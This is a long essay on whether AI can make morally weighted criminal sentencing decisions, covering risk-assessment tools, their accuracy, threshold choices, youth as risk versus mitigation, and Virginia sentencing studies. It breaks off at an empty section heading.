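# Can AI Make Morally Weighted Decisions? Prediction, Practical Wisdom and Criminal Sentencing

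## What a sentence must settle, and what the tools produce

Sentencing is the stage of a criminal case at which a court decides what happens to a person who has pleaded guilty or been convicted at trial. The options range from a fine through supervision in the community to prison. In many countries, judges now receive the output of a statistical tool along with the case papers, usually a score for how likely the offender is to commit another crime. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2023) lists 27 American states that use some form of risk assessment at sentencing, and six more in which at least one county uses or permits it. Judges in England and Wales have had such scores in their pre-sentence reports since the late 1990s, according to *AI be the judge* (Freiberger, 2024).

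A score of this kind predicts one thing about the future, but a judge passing sentence has to answer several questions, some of them moral, such as how badly the offender behaved or how far his youth should count in his favour. To assess whether artificial intelligence could answer the moral questions, and what would be lost if it did, we first need to know what answering them involves.

### What the judge has to decide

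In England and Wales, for example, section 57 of the Sentencing Act 2020 requires a court sentencing an adult to have regard to five purposes: the punishment of offenders, the reduction of crime (including by deterrence), reform and rehabilitation, the protection of the public, and reparation by offenders to the people they have harmed. An amendment that took effect in March 2026 clarified that "the public" includes victims of crime. The section does not rank the five purposes or specify how to weigh them against each other, so the judge must decide how much rehabilitation to give up for how much deterrence.

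In an invented case, a 19-year-old in England goes along with two friends in their late twenties to burgle a house while the owners are away. The friends planned the burglary. He keeps watch, then helps carry things out, including a ring that one of the owners got from her late mother. The police never find the ring. He has one earlier conviction, for stealing from a shop at 17. He grew up largely in care and has just started work with a roofing firm. He pleads guilty at the first hearing and says he is sorry.

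The five purposes support different sentences here. Punishment and perhaps deterrence favour custody. Rehabilitation favours keeping him in his job, and so does reparation, since he can pay the owner only if he is earning. Protection of the public could favour either, depending on what he would do next and how prison would affect him.

The main constraint on the judge is proportionality, the principle that the severity of a sentence should match the seriousness of the offence. The Act requires a custodial term to be the shortest one "commensurate with" that seriousness. To assess seriousness, the court must consider the offender's culpability and the harm. Harm includes what the offence caused, was intended to cause or might foreseeably have caused, so even if a burglar happens to find nobody at home, the court still considers the foreseeable harm to anyone who might have been there. Going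 along with older friends plausibly lowers the 19-year-old's culpability. The harm from the loss of the ring goes well beyond its price.

The court must follow any relevant sentencing guideline unless doing so would be contrary to the interests of justice. Where the guideline for an offence sets out categories of seriousness, the judge picks the one that most resembles the case, takes its starting point, and moves up for aggravating factors or down for mitigating ones. If no category is close enough, the judge need not use one. The old shop theft counts as aggravating only if the court thinks it can reasonably be treated that way, given the nature of that offence, its relevance to this one and the time since. In the offender's favour, the court must take account of the guilty plea and how early it came. The Sentencing Council writes the guidelines, and its *Miscellaneous amendments 2023-24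 Consultation Response* (2024) lists remorse, age or lack of maturity, and a difficult or deprived background among the mitigating factors. Nothing in the Act's rules on seriousness stops a court from considering other matters, and a separate provision preserves its power to mitigate for whatever it thinks relevant.

The UK Parliament sometimes does the weighing in advance. A third domestic burglary carries a minimum of three years, and section 57 does not apply where there is a mandatory sentence like this. The 19-year-old is far from that threshold, but he is affected by the Sentencing Act 2026, which creates a presumption that a court will suspend a term of 12 months or less, including detention in a young offender institution for someone aged 18 to 20. According to the Sentencing Council, the presumption covers convictions on or after 22 March 2026. Small differences in how much the judge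 counts his youth can therefore have large consequences, because he will probably go home if the term is ten months, but the presumption won't help him if it is fourteen.

Besides determining the disposal, sentencing has a "social and communicative function", according to the Sentencing Council's *Reconceptualising the effectiveness of sentencing*. The paper suggests that people may receive a milder sentence that recognises the harm to the victim better than a harsher one that seems perfunctory. On that view, the ring matters both as a reason for a heavier sentence and as something the owner needs to hear the court acknowledge.

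### Prediction, evaluation and decision

Prediction, evaluation and decision are different activities. A prediction is about what will happen, or how likely it is, and events can show it to be wrong. An evaluation is about how much something matters. A decision settles what to do. "He has a 40 per cent chance of another conviction within two years" is a prediction, "being led by older friends makes him much less to blame" is an evaluation, and "ten months, suspended" is a decision that draws on both.

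*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, builds the first and last of these into its notation. The outcome to be predicted, *Y*, is rearrest, a new conviction, or failure to appear in court. A tool computes an estimate of it, *Ŷ* = *f*(*X*), where *X* stands for the recorded facts about the person, such as age, charges and criminal history, and *f* is the formula that turns those facts into a forecast. The judge's decision, *D*, is a separate variable because the judge may also weigh things other than forecasts of this person's conduct, most obviously retribution, so even a perfect *f* would not determine *D*.

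How much a forecast leaves open depends on the kind of decision. Bail is about as close to a pure prediction problem as criminal justice gets. According to *Pretrial Assessment Tools* (2023), a research summary from the American bail reform project Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, US courts deciding whether to hold someone before trial may lawfully consider only two outcomes: whether the person will come to court, and the safety of the community, which in practice means whether the police will arrest the person again. Someone still has to decide how much risk is too much. Sentencing has several aims, and a forecast of reoffending bears directly on protecting the public and reducing crime, less directly on rehabilitation, and hardly at all on what the 19-year-old deserves for this burglary or what he owes the woman whose ring he took.

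Age shows the difference most clearly, because a defendant's youth can count against him in a prediction and for him in an evaluation. Stevenson and Doleac compare a man released at 70 after forty years in prison for murder with a 19-year-old convicted on a drug charge. The older man is less likely to reoffend, but nobody would infer that the 19-year-old has done something worse. Judges seem to act on this distinction. Among people convicted of lower-level nonviolent offences in Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found that young defendants received sentences about 23 per cent shorter than older defendants with the same risk score and guideline-recommended sentence, after allowing for differences between judges.

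In the same regression, Black defendants also receive sentences about 13 per cent longer than others with the same score and recommendation. Both numbers measure judges' departures from what the score alone would suggest, and a regression does not show whether the reasons for departing are good or bad. Calling a departure moral insight therefore requires an evaluation that someone has to make and defend.

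The phrase "moral weight" also has two senses. In the first, a consideration such as youth or harm has moral weight if it ought to count for or against a decision by some amount. Lawyers often use the phrase "weight" in this way. For example, the *Counsel* magazine article *Sentencing Council new general guideline for offences without specific guidelines* described the guideline's aim as ensuring that all relevant factors are "given appropriate weight". In the second, a person bears the moral weight of a decision by taking responsibility for a grave choice about a particular human being while aware of what it means for that human being's life.

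Giving a factor the right weight and taking responsibility for the sentence can each happen without the other. A system might give the 19-year-old's youth exactly the right weight without anyone taking responsibility for the months he spends locked up. A judge can agonize over the sentence, take full responsibility for it, and still have given his youth the wrong weight.

### Three kinds of system

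The tools courts have are mostly **risk scores**. The best known are COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial American product; the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which American courts use at the bail stage; the Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R), used worldwide for sentencing and probation; and OASys, the Offender Assessment System of England and Wales. These tools take a short list of facts about a person and produce a number or a category such as "high risk". The PSA uses nine items, all from criminal history records, while the District of Columbia's pretrial tool uses 43, including drug test results and social circumstances.

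The step in between is simpler than the word "algorithm" suggests. As Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research explain, developers start from a large set of records about people who have already been through the system, look for facts that go together with later arrests or missed hearings, and put those facts into a statistical model. For the PSA that model seems to have been a logistic regression, which has the form

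log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*₉*x*₉

Here *p* is the probability of the bad outcome, the *x*s are the nine items, and each *b* measures how strongly its item goes with that outcome. The developers rounded the odds ratios to whole numbers to make scoring easy, so a fact that multiplies the odds by 1.9 is worth two points. Somebody then adds up the points. COMPAS is harder to describe because its owner, Equivant, publishes little about it, but researchers who have tried to reconstruct it find nearly the same additive structure. The LSI-R's developers chose the form of the calculation from theory and earlier research instead of having a computer search for it. Freiberger points out that OASys is a fixed list of instructions that a human could follow.

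The points in such a score are predictive weights. If youth earns two points and an old conviction earns one, youth is more strongly associated with rearrest in the records, but that doesn't establish how much either factor should count against a person.

**Models that predict the sentence** would work on different data. In the naive version Freiberger describes, the developer trains a machine learning model, which finds its own patterns in examples, on information about past offenders, their offences and the sentences they received. If every armed robber in the data got ten years, the model proposes ten years for the next one. Its output is a prediction of what judges would do, though it looks like a decision because it is given in months or years. Since past judges did weigh youth, remorse and harm, their weights are somewhere in the model, which therefore gets closer to moral weight than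 a risk score does. But the model picks up the weights judges used whether or not they should have used them, including any pattern of harsher sentences for one ethnic group. Elizabeth Tiarks, a criminal law lecturer whom Freiberger interviewed, therefore finds it odd to train AI on judges' past decisions if the case for using it is that judges are biased.

**General language models**, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, were made for general use rather than for courts. Their developers train them on vast amounts of text to predict how a passage continues, then train them further to follow instructions and give answers that people find useful. They can take any written input, including the facts of the burglary, the guideline, the pre-sentence report and a letter from the roofing firm. The model generates its answer piece by piece, and the answer can include both a proposed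 sentence and a page of reasons that cite the defendant's youth and his friends' influence as mitigation. The output therefore has the form of an evaluation, unlike a risk score or a bare number of months. The reasons may, however, have had nothing to do with how the model arrived at the number.

Machine learning apparently hasn't replaced the points systems. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) conclude that most instruments in use around the world still rely on older statistical techniques. They found only one real-world application of advanced machine learning to this kind of risk assessment, a system at the Pennsylvania parole board. They could have missed a recent deployment, because their review mainly covers studies from 2010 to 2025, most of them American, and they did not search exhaustively.

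One likely reason is that machine learning does best with rich data such as images or text, and has little to find in the handful of facts these tools use. Stevenson and Doleac tested this by building an alternative to Virginia's sentencing tool. They used a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, and gave it far more information, including exact age, detailed criminal history and race. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, their model scored 0.591 and the state's tool 0.579, a difference within the margin of error.

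### How accurate the scores are

That scale is the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that a randomly chosen person who later reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. Coin tosses would achieve an AUC of 0.5, and an AUC of 1 means that every reoffender scored higher than every non-reoffender.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that a systematic review, *Predictive validity of pretrial risk assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021), found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial instruments, including COMPAS and the PSA. *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) found AUCs from 0.57 to 0.75 across 16 studies that each had more than 500 participants and did not involve the tool's developers. The LSI-R, the most studied of these tools, had an average AUC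 of 0.64, which means that it ranks a person who reoffended as higher risk than one who did not about 64 times in 100.

Desmarais and colleagues call the pretrial results mostly "good to excellent", while Fazel and colleagues call the sentencing results poor to moderate. The two ranges overlap almost completely, so much of the disagreement must be about how to label similar scores. Fazel and colleagues note that the usual benchmarks for a "good" AUC are inconsistent. The AUC also depends on who is in the sample. Virginia's 0.579 is low, but its tool ranks only people convicted of similar low-level offences, without the easy comparisons that raise the AUC elsewhere. The results suggest that the tools do better than chance by enough to matter over thousands of cases, but leave a great deal of uncertainty about any one case.

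The quality of the evidence is a bigger worry than the size of the numbers. Fazel and colleagues rated 14 of their 16 main studies at high risk of bias. Many of the American studies, for example, missed crimes that people committed after moving to another state. The researchers concede that their checklist comes from medicine and may be too strict for crime data. None of the 16 studies evaluated OASys, the tool most likely to appear in the 19-year-old's pre-sentence report. The researchers' search found two validation studies of OASys, covering 92,514 and 196,493 people, but its developers took part in both, and studies involving a tool's developers tend to report better results.

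A tool is well calibrated if its stated risks match what happens, so that about 10 per cent of the people it puts at 10 per cent reoffend. The AUC measures only how well a tool ranks people, and a tool could rank everyone perfectly and still have all its percentages wrong. Of the 36 studies that Fazel and colleagues collected, two reported calibration, both for a tool that predicts sexual reoffending. In one of them, the tool predicted nearly twice as many reoffenders as there were. For the other 34 studies, a judge who reads "high risk" in a report cannot tell from the published AUC whether 30 or 70 per cent of such people reoffend.

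## How moral weights enter a score, a threshold and a sentence

Even a perfectly calibrated score would rest on choices that data cannot settle. Someone has to decide which event the score should predict and which facts it may use before fitting a formula. Someone then has to decide how much risk justifies locking a person up, and how to account for the purposes of sentencing that a forecast doesn't address.

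### What to predict, and from which facts

Courts have records of arrests, charges and convictions, but not of every crime, so a developer has to pick one of these to stand in for crime. All three miss offences that nobody reports or solves. Arrests and charges also include people who did nothing wrong, while convictions leave out guilty people whose cases collapsed.

Whether a tool predicts new charges or new convictions can greatly change its risk estimates. In the Virginia data analysed in Stevenson and Doleac's 2019 working paper, between 12 and 16 per cent of nonviolent offenders had a new felony conviction within three years of their sentence, but between 33 and 40 per cent had a new felony charge. Most charges that did not lead to a felony conviction were dismissed or bargained down to a misdemeanour. An ordinary defendant could therefore be rated a 14 per cent risk or a 36 per cent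 risk, and both figures would be accurate. Virginia's tool predicts convictions. A developer choosing between the two would have to judge whether it is worse to overlook offenders who avoided a felony record through a plea bargain or to count unproven accusations.

The choice of inputs raises similar questions. The score that Virginia used for nonviolent offenders from 2002 to 2013 added up points for the type of offence, criminal record, recent arrests, gender, age, employment and marital status. Being under 30 added 13 points, while five or more previous adult incarcerations added nine. Race was not an input, but among defendants facing prison, white people were 11 percentage points more likely to be classed as low-risk than Black people with the same guideline-recommended sentence. Previous incarceration, employment, gender and marital status contributed most to the gap. A legislator might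 reasonably think that being single or out of work shouldn't count against anyone at sentencing, however well it predicts reoffending, because neither is an offence. Virginia later dropped the socioeconomic items, and Stevenson and Doleac found no sign that sentences, reoffending or racial gaps changed. Leaving out a fact can also do harm. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite research suggesting that a tool that treats women like men can overstate women's risk.

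Removing race from the inputs also does not settle what would make a score fair. One standard requires that Black and white defendants who score 35 per cent reoffend at the same rate. Another requires that, in each group, the tool wrongly flag the same share of people who do not reoffend and miss the same share of those who do. If recorded reoffending rates differ between the groups, an imperfect tool cannot meet both standards, so someone has to decide which kind of unfairness to accept.

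### Where to set the threshold

Suppose a court must either detain a person or release him, as at a bail hearing, and let *p* be the probability that he will commit a crime if he is free. The court could release someone who goes on to offend, which has a cost *C*(release), or it could detain someone who would have stayed out of trouble, which has a cost *C*(detention). Release is a mistake only if he would offend, so its expected cost is *p* × *C*(release). Detention is a mistake only if he would not, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C*(detention). The court should therefore detain him if

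*p* × *C*(release) > (1 − *p*) × *C*(detention)

Multiplying out the right-hand side and collecting the terms in *p* gives *p* × (*C*(release) + *C*(detention)) > *C*(detention). So the court should detain him if *p* is above a threshold *p*\*, where

*p*\* = *C*(detention) / (*C*(detention) + *C*(release))

For a man whose risk is 0.35, the answer depends entirely on the costs:

| How bad the two errors are | Threshold *p*\* | Decision at *p* = 0.35 |
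|---|---|---|
| A release error is four times as bad | 0.20 | Detain |
| The errors are equally bad | 0.50 | Release |
| A needless detention is four times as bad | 0.80 | Release |

These weights express how much a stranger's injury or loss matters compared with months of an innocent person's liberty, and nobody can look them up. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also ask whether a 35 per cent risk should count as high, and conclude that the choice of threshold is normative, not empirical.

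The earlier choice of which outcome to predict also affects who is jailed. At a threshold of 0.20, the ordinary Virginia defendant would be released if the score predicted convictions but jailed if it predicted charges, unless whoever set the threshold had raised it for charges because a new charge is a less serious failure than a new conviction.

The formula also gives no weight to the harm of detaining a man who would have offended. He still loses his liberty, and perhaps his job. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, who compare people deciding alone with people using AI, give a more general version that can assign a separate weight to each correct decision as well as each error. If detention is equally bad whether or not the person would have offended, the rule becomes "detain if *p* × *C*(release) > *C*(detention)". When a release error is four times as bad as detention, the threshold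 rises from 0.20 to 0.25. When the two are equally bad, it rises from 0.50 to 1, which nobody's risk can exceed, so the court should detain no one. Whether to count the suffering of people who would have reoffended is thus a large moral question, and anyone who uses the simpler formula implicitly answers no.

Virginia set its cutoff by how many people it wanted to divert, not by weighing the harms of each kind of error. The state had lengthened sentences for violent offenders and wanted to free prison beds by diverting 25 per cent of nonviolent offenders to probation or other lesser punishments. Its sentencing commission therefore put the cutoff where the lowest-scoring 25 per cent fell below it. If everyone's risk doubled, the same people would still qualify. The cutoff also implies a ratio between the harms of the two errors, even if nobody states one. If people at the cutoff had, say,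 a 10 per cent chance of a new conviction, then refusing to divert them because of their risk would imply that a release error is nine times as bad as needless custody.

Officials can also change the recommendations attached to a score without changing its predictions. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that bail decisions in Kentucky changed when the recommendations did, even though the predictions stayed the same. Policymakers also choose whether a score can raise or lower a sentence. The 2017 revision of the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal law, urges courts to use risk to divert lower-risk defendants, according to *Assessing Risk* (2019). Virginia's score for nonviolent offenders could trigger only a recommendation for a lighter sentence, while its score for sex offenders could only raise the top of the recommended range, by as much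 as 300 per cent. *The Institutional Life of Algorithmic Risk Assessment* (Solow-Niederman, Choi and Van den Broeck, 2019) examines proxies and thresholds under SB 10, a Californian bail statute, and asks legislators to pay more attention to whether central or local authorities make such choices.

### Youth as risk and as excuse

A sentencing court needs more than a threshold, because risk is only one of the things it has to consider. Take a deliberately crude formula in which every number is invented. The sentence in months is

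*s* = *d* + 20*p*

where *d* is the term the offender deserves for what he did and *p* is the probability that he will offend again. The 20 is an exchange rate between public safety and the offender's liberty: every extra ten percentage points of risk cost him two months.

A 40-year-old burglar with *d* = 18 and *p* = 0.20 gets 18 + 4 = 22 months. A 19-year-old who commits the same burglary has *p* = 0.35. If his youth makes no difference to what he deserves, he gets 18 + 7 = 25 months. If it lowers *d* to 12, he gets 12 + 7 = 19 months.

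His youth adds three months through the risk term, so it lengthens his sentence overall if the court takes less than three months off *d* for immaturity, and shortens it if the court takes off more. If the discount stays at six months but the exchange rate rises from 20 to 50, the older man gets 28 months and the younger gets 29 and a half. Good records could establish that *p* is 0.35, but not that the discount should be six months rather than two, or that the rate should be 20 rather than 50.

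Adding risk to desert is itself a moral commitment. Some theories of punishment treat desert as a ceiling, so a court may go below *d* for a low-risk offender but never above it. On that view, the 19-year-old with *d* = 12 could not get more than 12 months, however high his risk.

Stevenson and Slobogin (2018), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth*, accept that a judge pursuing several aims may have to balance the effect of youth on risk against its effect on blame. But they argue that youth can never add to blame, since everyone passes through it and nobody controls it. They worry that judges will blame young defendants more without noticing, because a label such as "high risk of violence" suggests bad character, even though a person may have received it mostly for being 19.

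They compare the danger to a Florida murder case, *Huckaby v. Florida*. The trial court accepted that the defendant's serious mental illness reduced his blame, then sentenced him to death partly because of the gruesome way he had killed. The state's supreme court reversed the sentence because, as far as the record showed, the illness had caused the gruesomeness. In effect, the trial court had counted the illness both for and against him when judging how much he was to blame.

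Age has a large effect on the scores. Stevenson and Slobogin partly reconstructed the COMPAS score for violent reoffending and found that age alone could explain almost 60 per cent of its variation, far more than criminal history. This figure is approximate because the reconstruction lacked some inputs, such as education and work, and its seven factors together explained 72 per cent of the variation. Sawyer (2018), in *Breaking open the "black box"*, a summary for the advocacy group Prison Policy Initiative, adds that 18-year-olds had scores twice as high on average as 40-year-olds. The Public Safety Assessment's points are public, and being under 23 contributes as much as three or more earlier violent convictions. Stevenson and Slobogin also checked seven published tools and found that all of them gave youth at least as much weight as criminal history.

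A judge who knows this can correct for it. But Sawyer cites a survey of Virginia judges in which only 29 per cent were "very familiar" with the tool they used. Not all judges treat youth as an excuse, either. Stevenson and Slobogin cite a review of about 60 studies, in which older offenders received longer sentences in 40 per cent of the studies and shorter ones in 57 per cent.

### What Virginia's judges did with the score

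Virginia introduced its nonviolent score statewide in July 2002. It applied to people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences who had no violent convictions and for whom the guidelines recommended jail or prison. If a defendant scored below the cutoff, a ticked box on the cover sheet recommended an alternative punishment, but judges could ignore the recommendation. The score appeared on a later page and only ranked defendants, without estimating their chance of reoffending.

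To see whether the recommendation mattered, Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants just below the cutoff with those just above it, who were nearly identical apart from the ticked box. To measure the overall effect, they compared the change in sentences after 2002 for eligible defendants with the change for those ineligible because of their offence, a violent conviction or a guideline recommendation without jail or prison. They then checked whether the change differed between defendants under 23 and older ones, and between Black and white defendants.

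The recommendation affected sentencing. Defendants just above the cutoff were 6 percentage points more likely to be locked up than those just below, and their sentences were about 23 per cent longer. Still, judges chose diversion in only 44 per cent of the cases where it was recommended.

The hoped-for benefits did not appear. The published study's *Online Appendix* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2023), which covers 64,675 cases, estimates small increases in incarceration, sentence length and new convictions within three years of sentencing, all of which could be due to chance. When Stevenson and Doleac counted three years from release instead, the estimated increase in reconvictions was 1.6 percentage points, which is harder to attribute to chance.

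Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024) reports a study of over 50,000 Virginia convictions whose results seem to conflict with Stevenson and Doleac's. The two may be compatible, since the Tulane finding is about low-risk offenders, and Stevenson and Doleac also found that sentences fell by about 7 per cent for the lowest-risk people. Sentences for those with the highest predicted risk rose by about 10 per cent. Judges apparently treated an empty box as a reason for a harsher sentence, although the state had meant the score only to reduce punishment. *The Counterintuitive Consequences of Sex Offender Risk Assessments at Sentencing* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2023) reports that Virginia's sex offender tool also had an unintended effect. The state meant it to lengthen sentences, and it did so for sexual assault, but sentences for rape fell.

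Age partly explains why the nonviolent score failed to reduce crime. Defendants under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to be diverted than older ones with the same score and recommended sentence, whether or not the box was ticked. Judges were also more lenient to women and to unemployed people, which Stevenson and Doleac take as a sign of mercy. Judges were less lenient to Black defendants. In the highest risk category, they were about three percentage points less likely to divert a Black defendant than a white one with a similar score and recommended sentence.

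Stevenson and Doleac then simulated what would have happened if judges had obeyed the score. The state never specified an exact sentence for each score, so they had to define what obeying it meant. In some versions all low-risk defendants avoid custody, while in others those facing prison get 12 months in jail instead. The table shows the range across the four versions in the appendix, alongside the study's estimates of what actually happened.

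| | Actual effect of adopting the score | Simulated effect of strict adherence |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length, all eligible defendants | No clear change | 12 to 51 per cent shorter |
| Sentence length, under-23s relative to older defendants | About 12 per cent longer | 23 to 74 per cent longer |
| Chance of incarceration, under-23s relative to older defendants | About 4 points higher | 8 to 16 points higher |
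| Sentence length, Black relative to white defendants | No clear change | From 7 per cent shorter to 18 per cent longer |

The result for age holds in every version, but the result for race is clearly distinguishable from zero in only one, an 18 per cent increase in a version that spares every low-risk defendant custody. The forecast is the same in every version. Black defendants were less likely to be labelled low-risk, so the more a version favoured defendants with that label, the worse Black defendants fared relative to white defendants. The study found no clear statewide change in racial disparities when the score was introduced, but among the half of judges who responded to it most, sentences for Black defendants rose by about 17 per cent relative to those for white defendants in the working paper.

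Strict adherence would therefore have meant much less punishment overall, with more of it falling on the young. Some people would accept that tradeoff. Virginia's judges mostly rejected it, though prosecutors may be partly responsible, since most of the convictions came from guilty pleas that prosecutors often negotiated.

### Omitted payoffs

An omitted payoff is an aim that a human decision-maker pursues but the predicted outcome does not measure. It can make a judge look like a bad forecaster. Suppose a judge sends the invented 40-year-old to prison and puts the 19-year-old under supervision because she thinks the older man has less excuse. An algorithm that ranks the men only by *p* would imprison the 19-year-old instead, and in 100 such pairs it would leave 15 fewer future offenders at liberty. A researcher who compares the two on reoffending alone will conclude that the judge made a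 prediction error, even if she knew both men's risks exactly.

This matters for the research that made risk scores attractive. In a 2018 simulation by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, an algorithm deciding who stays in jail before trial could have cut crime by up to 24 per cent without adding to the jail population. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that such studies overestimate judges' errors, because judges dislike jailing teenagers and young adults at any stage. If they are right about bail, however, judges are pursuing an aim that the law doesn't let them pursue there. The public would still be giving up some safety out of mercy towards the young, and that would need to be justified.

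It seems more likely than not that much of the leniency Virginia's judges showed young defendants reflects a view that young people are less culpable, but the sentencing records alone can't prove it. The judges might have underestimated how often young people reoffend, which would produce the same pattern, or responded to facts that nobody recorded. They do not seem to have been responding to recorded signs of low risk that the state's tool had missed, because the leniency hardly changed when Stevenson and Doleac added their own alternative risk score to the regression. Stevenson and Doleac support the culpability explanation by pointing to the long tradition of treating young offenders as less culpable. *Young and Dangerous*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, similarly appeals to centuries of doctrine on punishing youth.

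Some omitted payoffs reflect poorly on judges. Virginia's legislature decides every eight years whether to reappoint each judge, and many of the people Stevenson and Doleac interviewed said that a judge faces worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for locking up someone who would not have reoffended. A judge who acts on this concern adds the risk to her own career to *C*(release) in the threshold formula.

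### Writing the missing aims in

The obvious reply to the objection that a risk score leaves out desert is to add desert, as the invented formula did with *d*. In *Sentencing by Computer*, Bagaric and Wolf (2018) propose an algorithm that would include every relevant variable and give each aim of sentencing an appropriate weight. They argue that sentencing suits a computer unusually well because the law already lists the aims and considerations, many penalties already follow from something close to arithmetic, and the court has settled the facts by then. A written formula would also be consistent, and anyone could inspect it. They concede that judges' more nuanced knowledge may be hard to program, but think the difficulty can be overcome.

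Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) examine systems that predict what will happen to individuals and make decisions on that basis, and conclude that redesigning these systems does not easily remove their flaws. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to improve a risk score by adding variables. It is a weaker objection to a program that doesn't decide by prediction, such as the one Thomsen (2020) defends in *Iudicium ex Machinae*.

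Thomsen, then a researcher at the Danish Institute for Human Rights, agrees that machine learning won't work for sentencing. A model can learn to forecast rain from records of whether it rained, but there are no records of which past sentences were just, and he thinks many past sentences were far too harsh. He would have people program the system by hand from a theory of just sentencing.

He then takes up the objection that every case is unique. Every case has endless features, including the temperature in Marrakesh at the time of the offence, but only a few matter morally, and a theory of just sentencing specifies which ones and how. The programmer can include any feature that matters, and a human judge can enter whether it is present. When people have to combine several features, they tend to use mental shortcuts and rationalise afterwards, whereas a computer can apply a complicated formula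 exactly. He concludes that a properly designed program would come closer to the just sentence than a judge would, and that all else being equal we should use it, because we have a moral reason to use whatever method comes closest.

The argument depends heavily on the program being "properly designed", meaning that it contains the correct theory with the correct weights. Such a program would do better than a judge who has to improvise, but nobody can test whether a given program meets that description, for the same reason that Thomsen gives up on machine learning. A risk score can be shown to be wrong when people it ranks as safe commit crimes, but no comparable event reveals the error when a program takes two months off a sentence for the offender's youth and should have taken six.

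Thomsen's judge would enter whether mitigating circumstances are present. In the burglary by the 19-year-old, it's obvious that he was young and that his friends were older, but it's hard to decide how much less he is to blame because of it. If the judge enters a number for that, she has made the moral judgement herself and left the computer to do the addition. If the program supplies the number, it must be the same for every 19-year-old who fits the description, and philosophers have argued since Aristotle over whether the right weight can vary between such cases.

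Even if everyone agreed on the relevant features, one could still object that desert and safety share no common scale, so no exchange rate between them could be correct. One argument for this starts with a judge who thinks that neither ten months in custody nor a demanding community order is the better sentence. If the two were equal in value, a slight improvement to the community order, such as one more session of useful training, should make it the better option. Yet she may reasonably be as torn as before. This suggests that the options weren't equal, and that there was no single quantity for a computer to calculate.

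When moral theories disagree, Thomsen proposes maximising expected moral choiceworthiness. We would multiply how strongly each theory favours an option by our confidence in that theory, then add up the results. He thinks computers are well suited to combining theories this way. But the method needs a common scale too. With invented numbers again, suppose we have 60 per cent confidence in a desert theory that favours a suspended sentence by 10 units, and 40 per cent in a public-protection theory that favours immediate custody by 12. The suspended sentence wins by 6 to 4.8 if the units are equal, but neither theory provides a conversion rate. If one unit on the protection theory is worth one and a half on the desert theory, custody wins by 7.2 to 6.

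A defender of the computer could reply that judges also pass sentence every day without a common scale. That seems right, and if no rate is correct, neither a program nor a judge discovers the just sentence. A legislature could still adopt one rate openly and apply it to everyone, which might be fairer than letting each judge use a private one. The case for the program would then rest on consistency and public accountability rather than on its being closer to the moral truth.

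Much the same is true of the worry that there may be no single right sentence. Perhaps anything from eight to twelve months would be just for the 19-year-old. A judge who chose nine and a colleague who chose eleven would then both be right, and a computer that always gave ten would be no closer to justice than either. The computer could still have an advantage, because it would never give fifteen and would give equal terms to offenders with equal claims. But its weights would have to be good enough to produce a sentence within the range, and an error in them would affect every case.

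The United States has already tried writing weights down in its federal sentencing guidelines, which use a grid based mainly on the seriousness of the offence and the offender's criminal record. Bagaric and Wolf describe how an offence at level 15 carries 18 to 24 months for a first offender and 41 to 51 months for someone with a long enough record. They consider sentencing grids a key cause of mass incarceration in America, because legislators and officials set the numbers too high. The Supreme Court made the federal guidelines advisory in 2005, and by 2016 only 49 per cent of federal sentences were within the recommended range.

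Bagaric and Wolf nevertheless hope that moving to computers would prompt people to rethink what the weights should be. Thomsen thinks a just sentencing program is possible in principle, but he fears that politicians competing to look tough on crime would probably misuse it, and he suggests that perhaps we ought not to try. The history of sentencing grids favours Thomsen's prediction.

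## What judges see that the data leave out

A judge at a hearing learns things that no risk score uses. She hears how the defendant talks about what he did, and she may notice that his employer has taken the day off to sit at the back of the court. Such things improve her decision only if they are informative about the defendant, and some may sway her without being informative. Defenders of human judgement often call them intangible factors and assume that they help. Most of the evidence on this comes from bail, where researchers can compare the judge's forecast with what happened.

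### Information and noise

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi express the difference between machine and judge in two formulas. The machine's forecast is

*Ŷ*ₘ = *f*(*X*)

and the judge's is

*Ŷ*ₕ = *g*(*X*, *U*, *ε*)

*X* again stands for the recorded facts. *U* is unobserved information, meaning relevant facts that the judge has but the data lack, such as a gang tattoo. *ε* is noise, the influence of irrelevant or barely informative cues, such as the judge's fatigue. The functions *f* and *g* differ because a judge and a machine may combine the same facts in different ways.

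Some cues are hard to classify as information or noise. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi count expressions of remorse as information (*U*) and demeanour as noise (*ε*), but judges often infer remorse from demeanour. Lowered eyes, for example, belong in *U* if judges can tell from them whether a defendant is sorry, and in *ε* otherwise.

A simplified model shows when the extra information is worth having. Suppose the judge and the machine start from the same estimate, which makes the best possible use of the recorded facts. Let *u* be the amount by which the unrecorded facts raise or lower the defendant's true risk, *k* the share of *u* that the judge picks up, and *e* the amount by which noise shifts her estimate. Both *u* and *e* average zero over many cases and are unrelated to each other. The machine's average squared error is then Var(*u*), the variance of *u*, while the judge's is (1 − *k*)²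 Var(*u*) + Var(*e*). She forecasts better than the machine only if

Var(*e*) < *k*(2 − *k*) Var(*u*)

If the unrecorded facts typically move the risk by 10 percentage points, a judge who picks up all of them forecasts better than the machine as long as noise typically moves her estimate by less than 10 points. If she picks up half, the noise must stay below about 8.7 points. A judge can therefore have much more information than the machine and still forecast worse because her estimates are noisy.

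A judge might also ignore most of the information in front of her. In an experiment that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, a rule with only two factors best described the bail decisions of 75.5 per cent of participants. A later study found the same pattern in the records of two British courts.

### Broken legs

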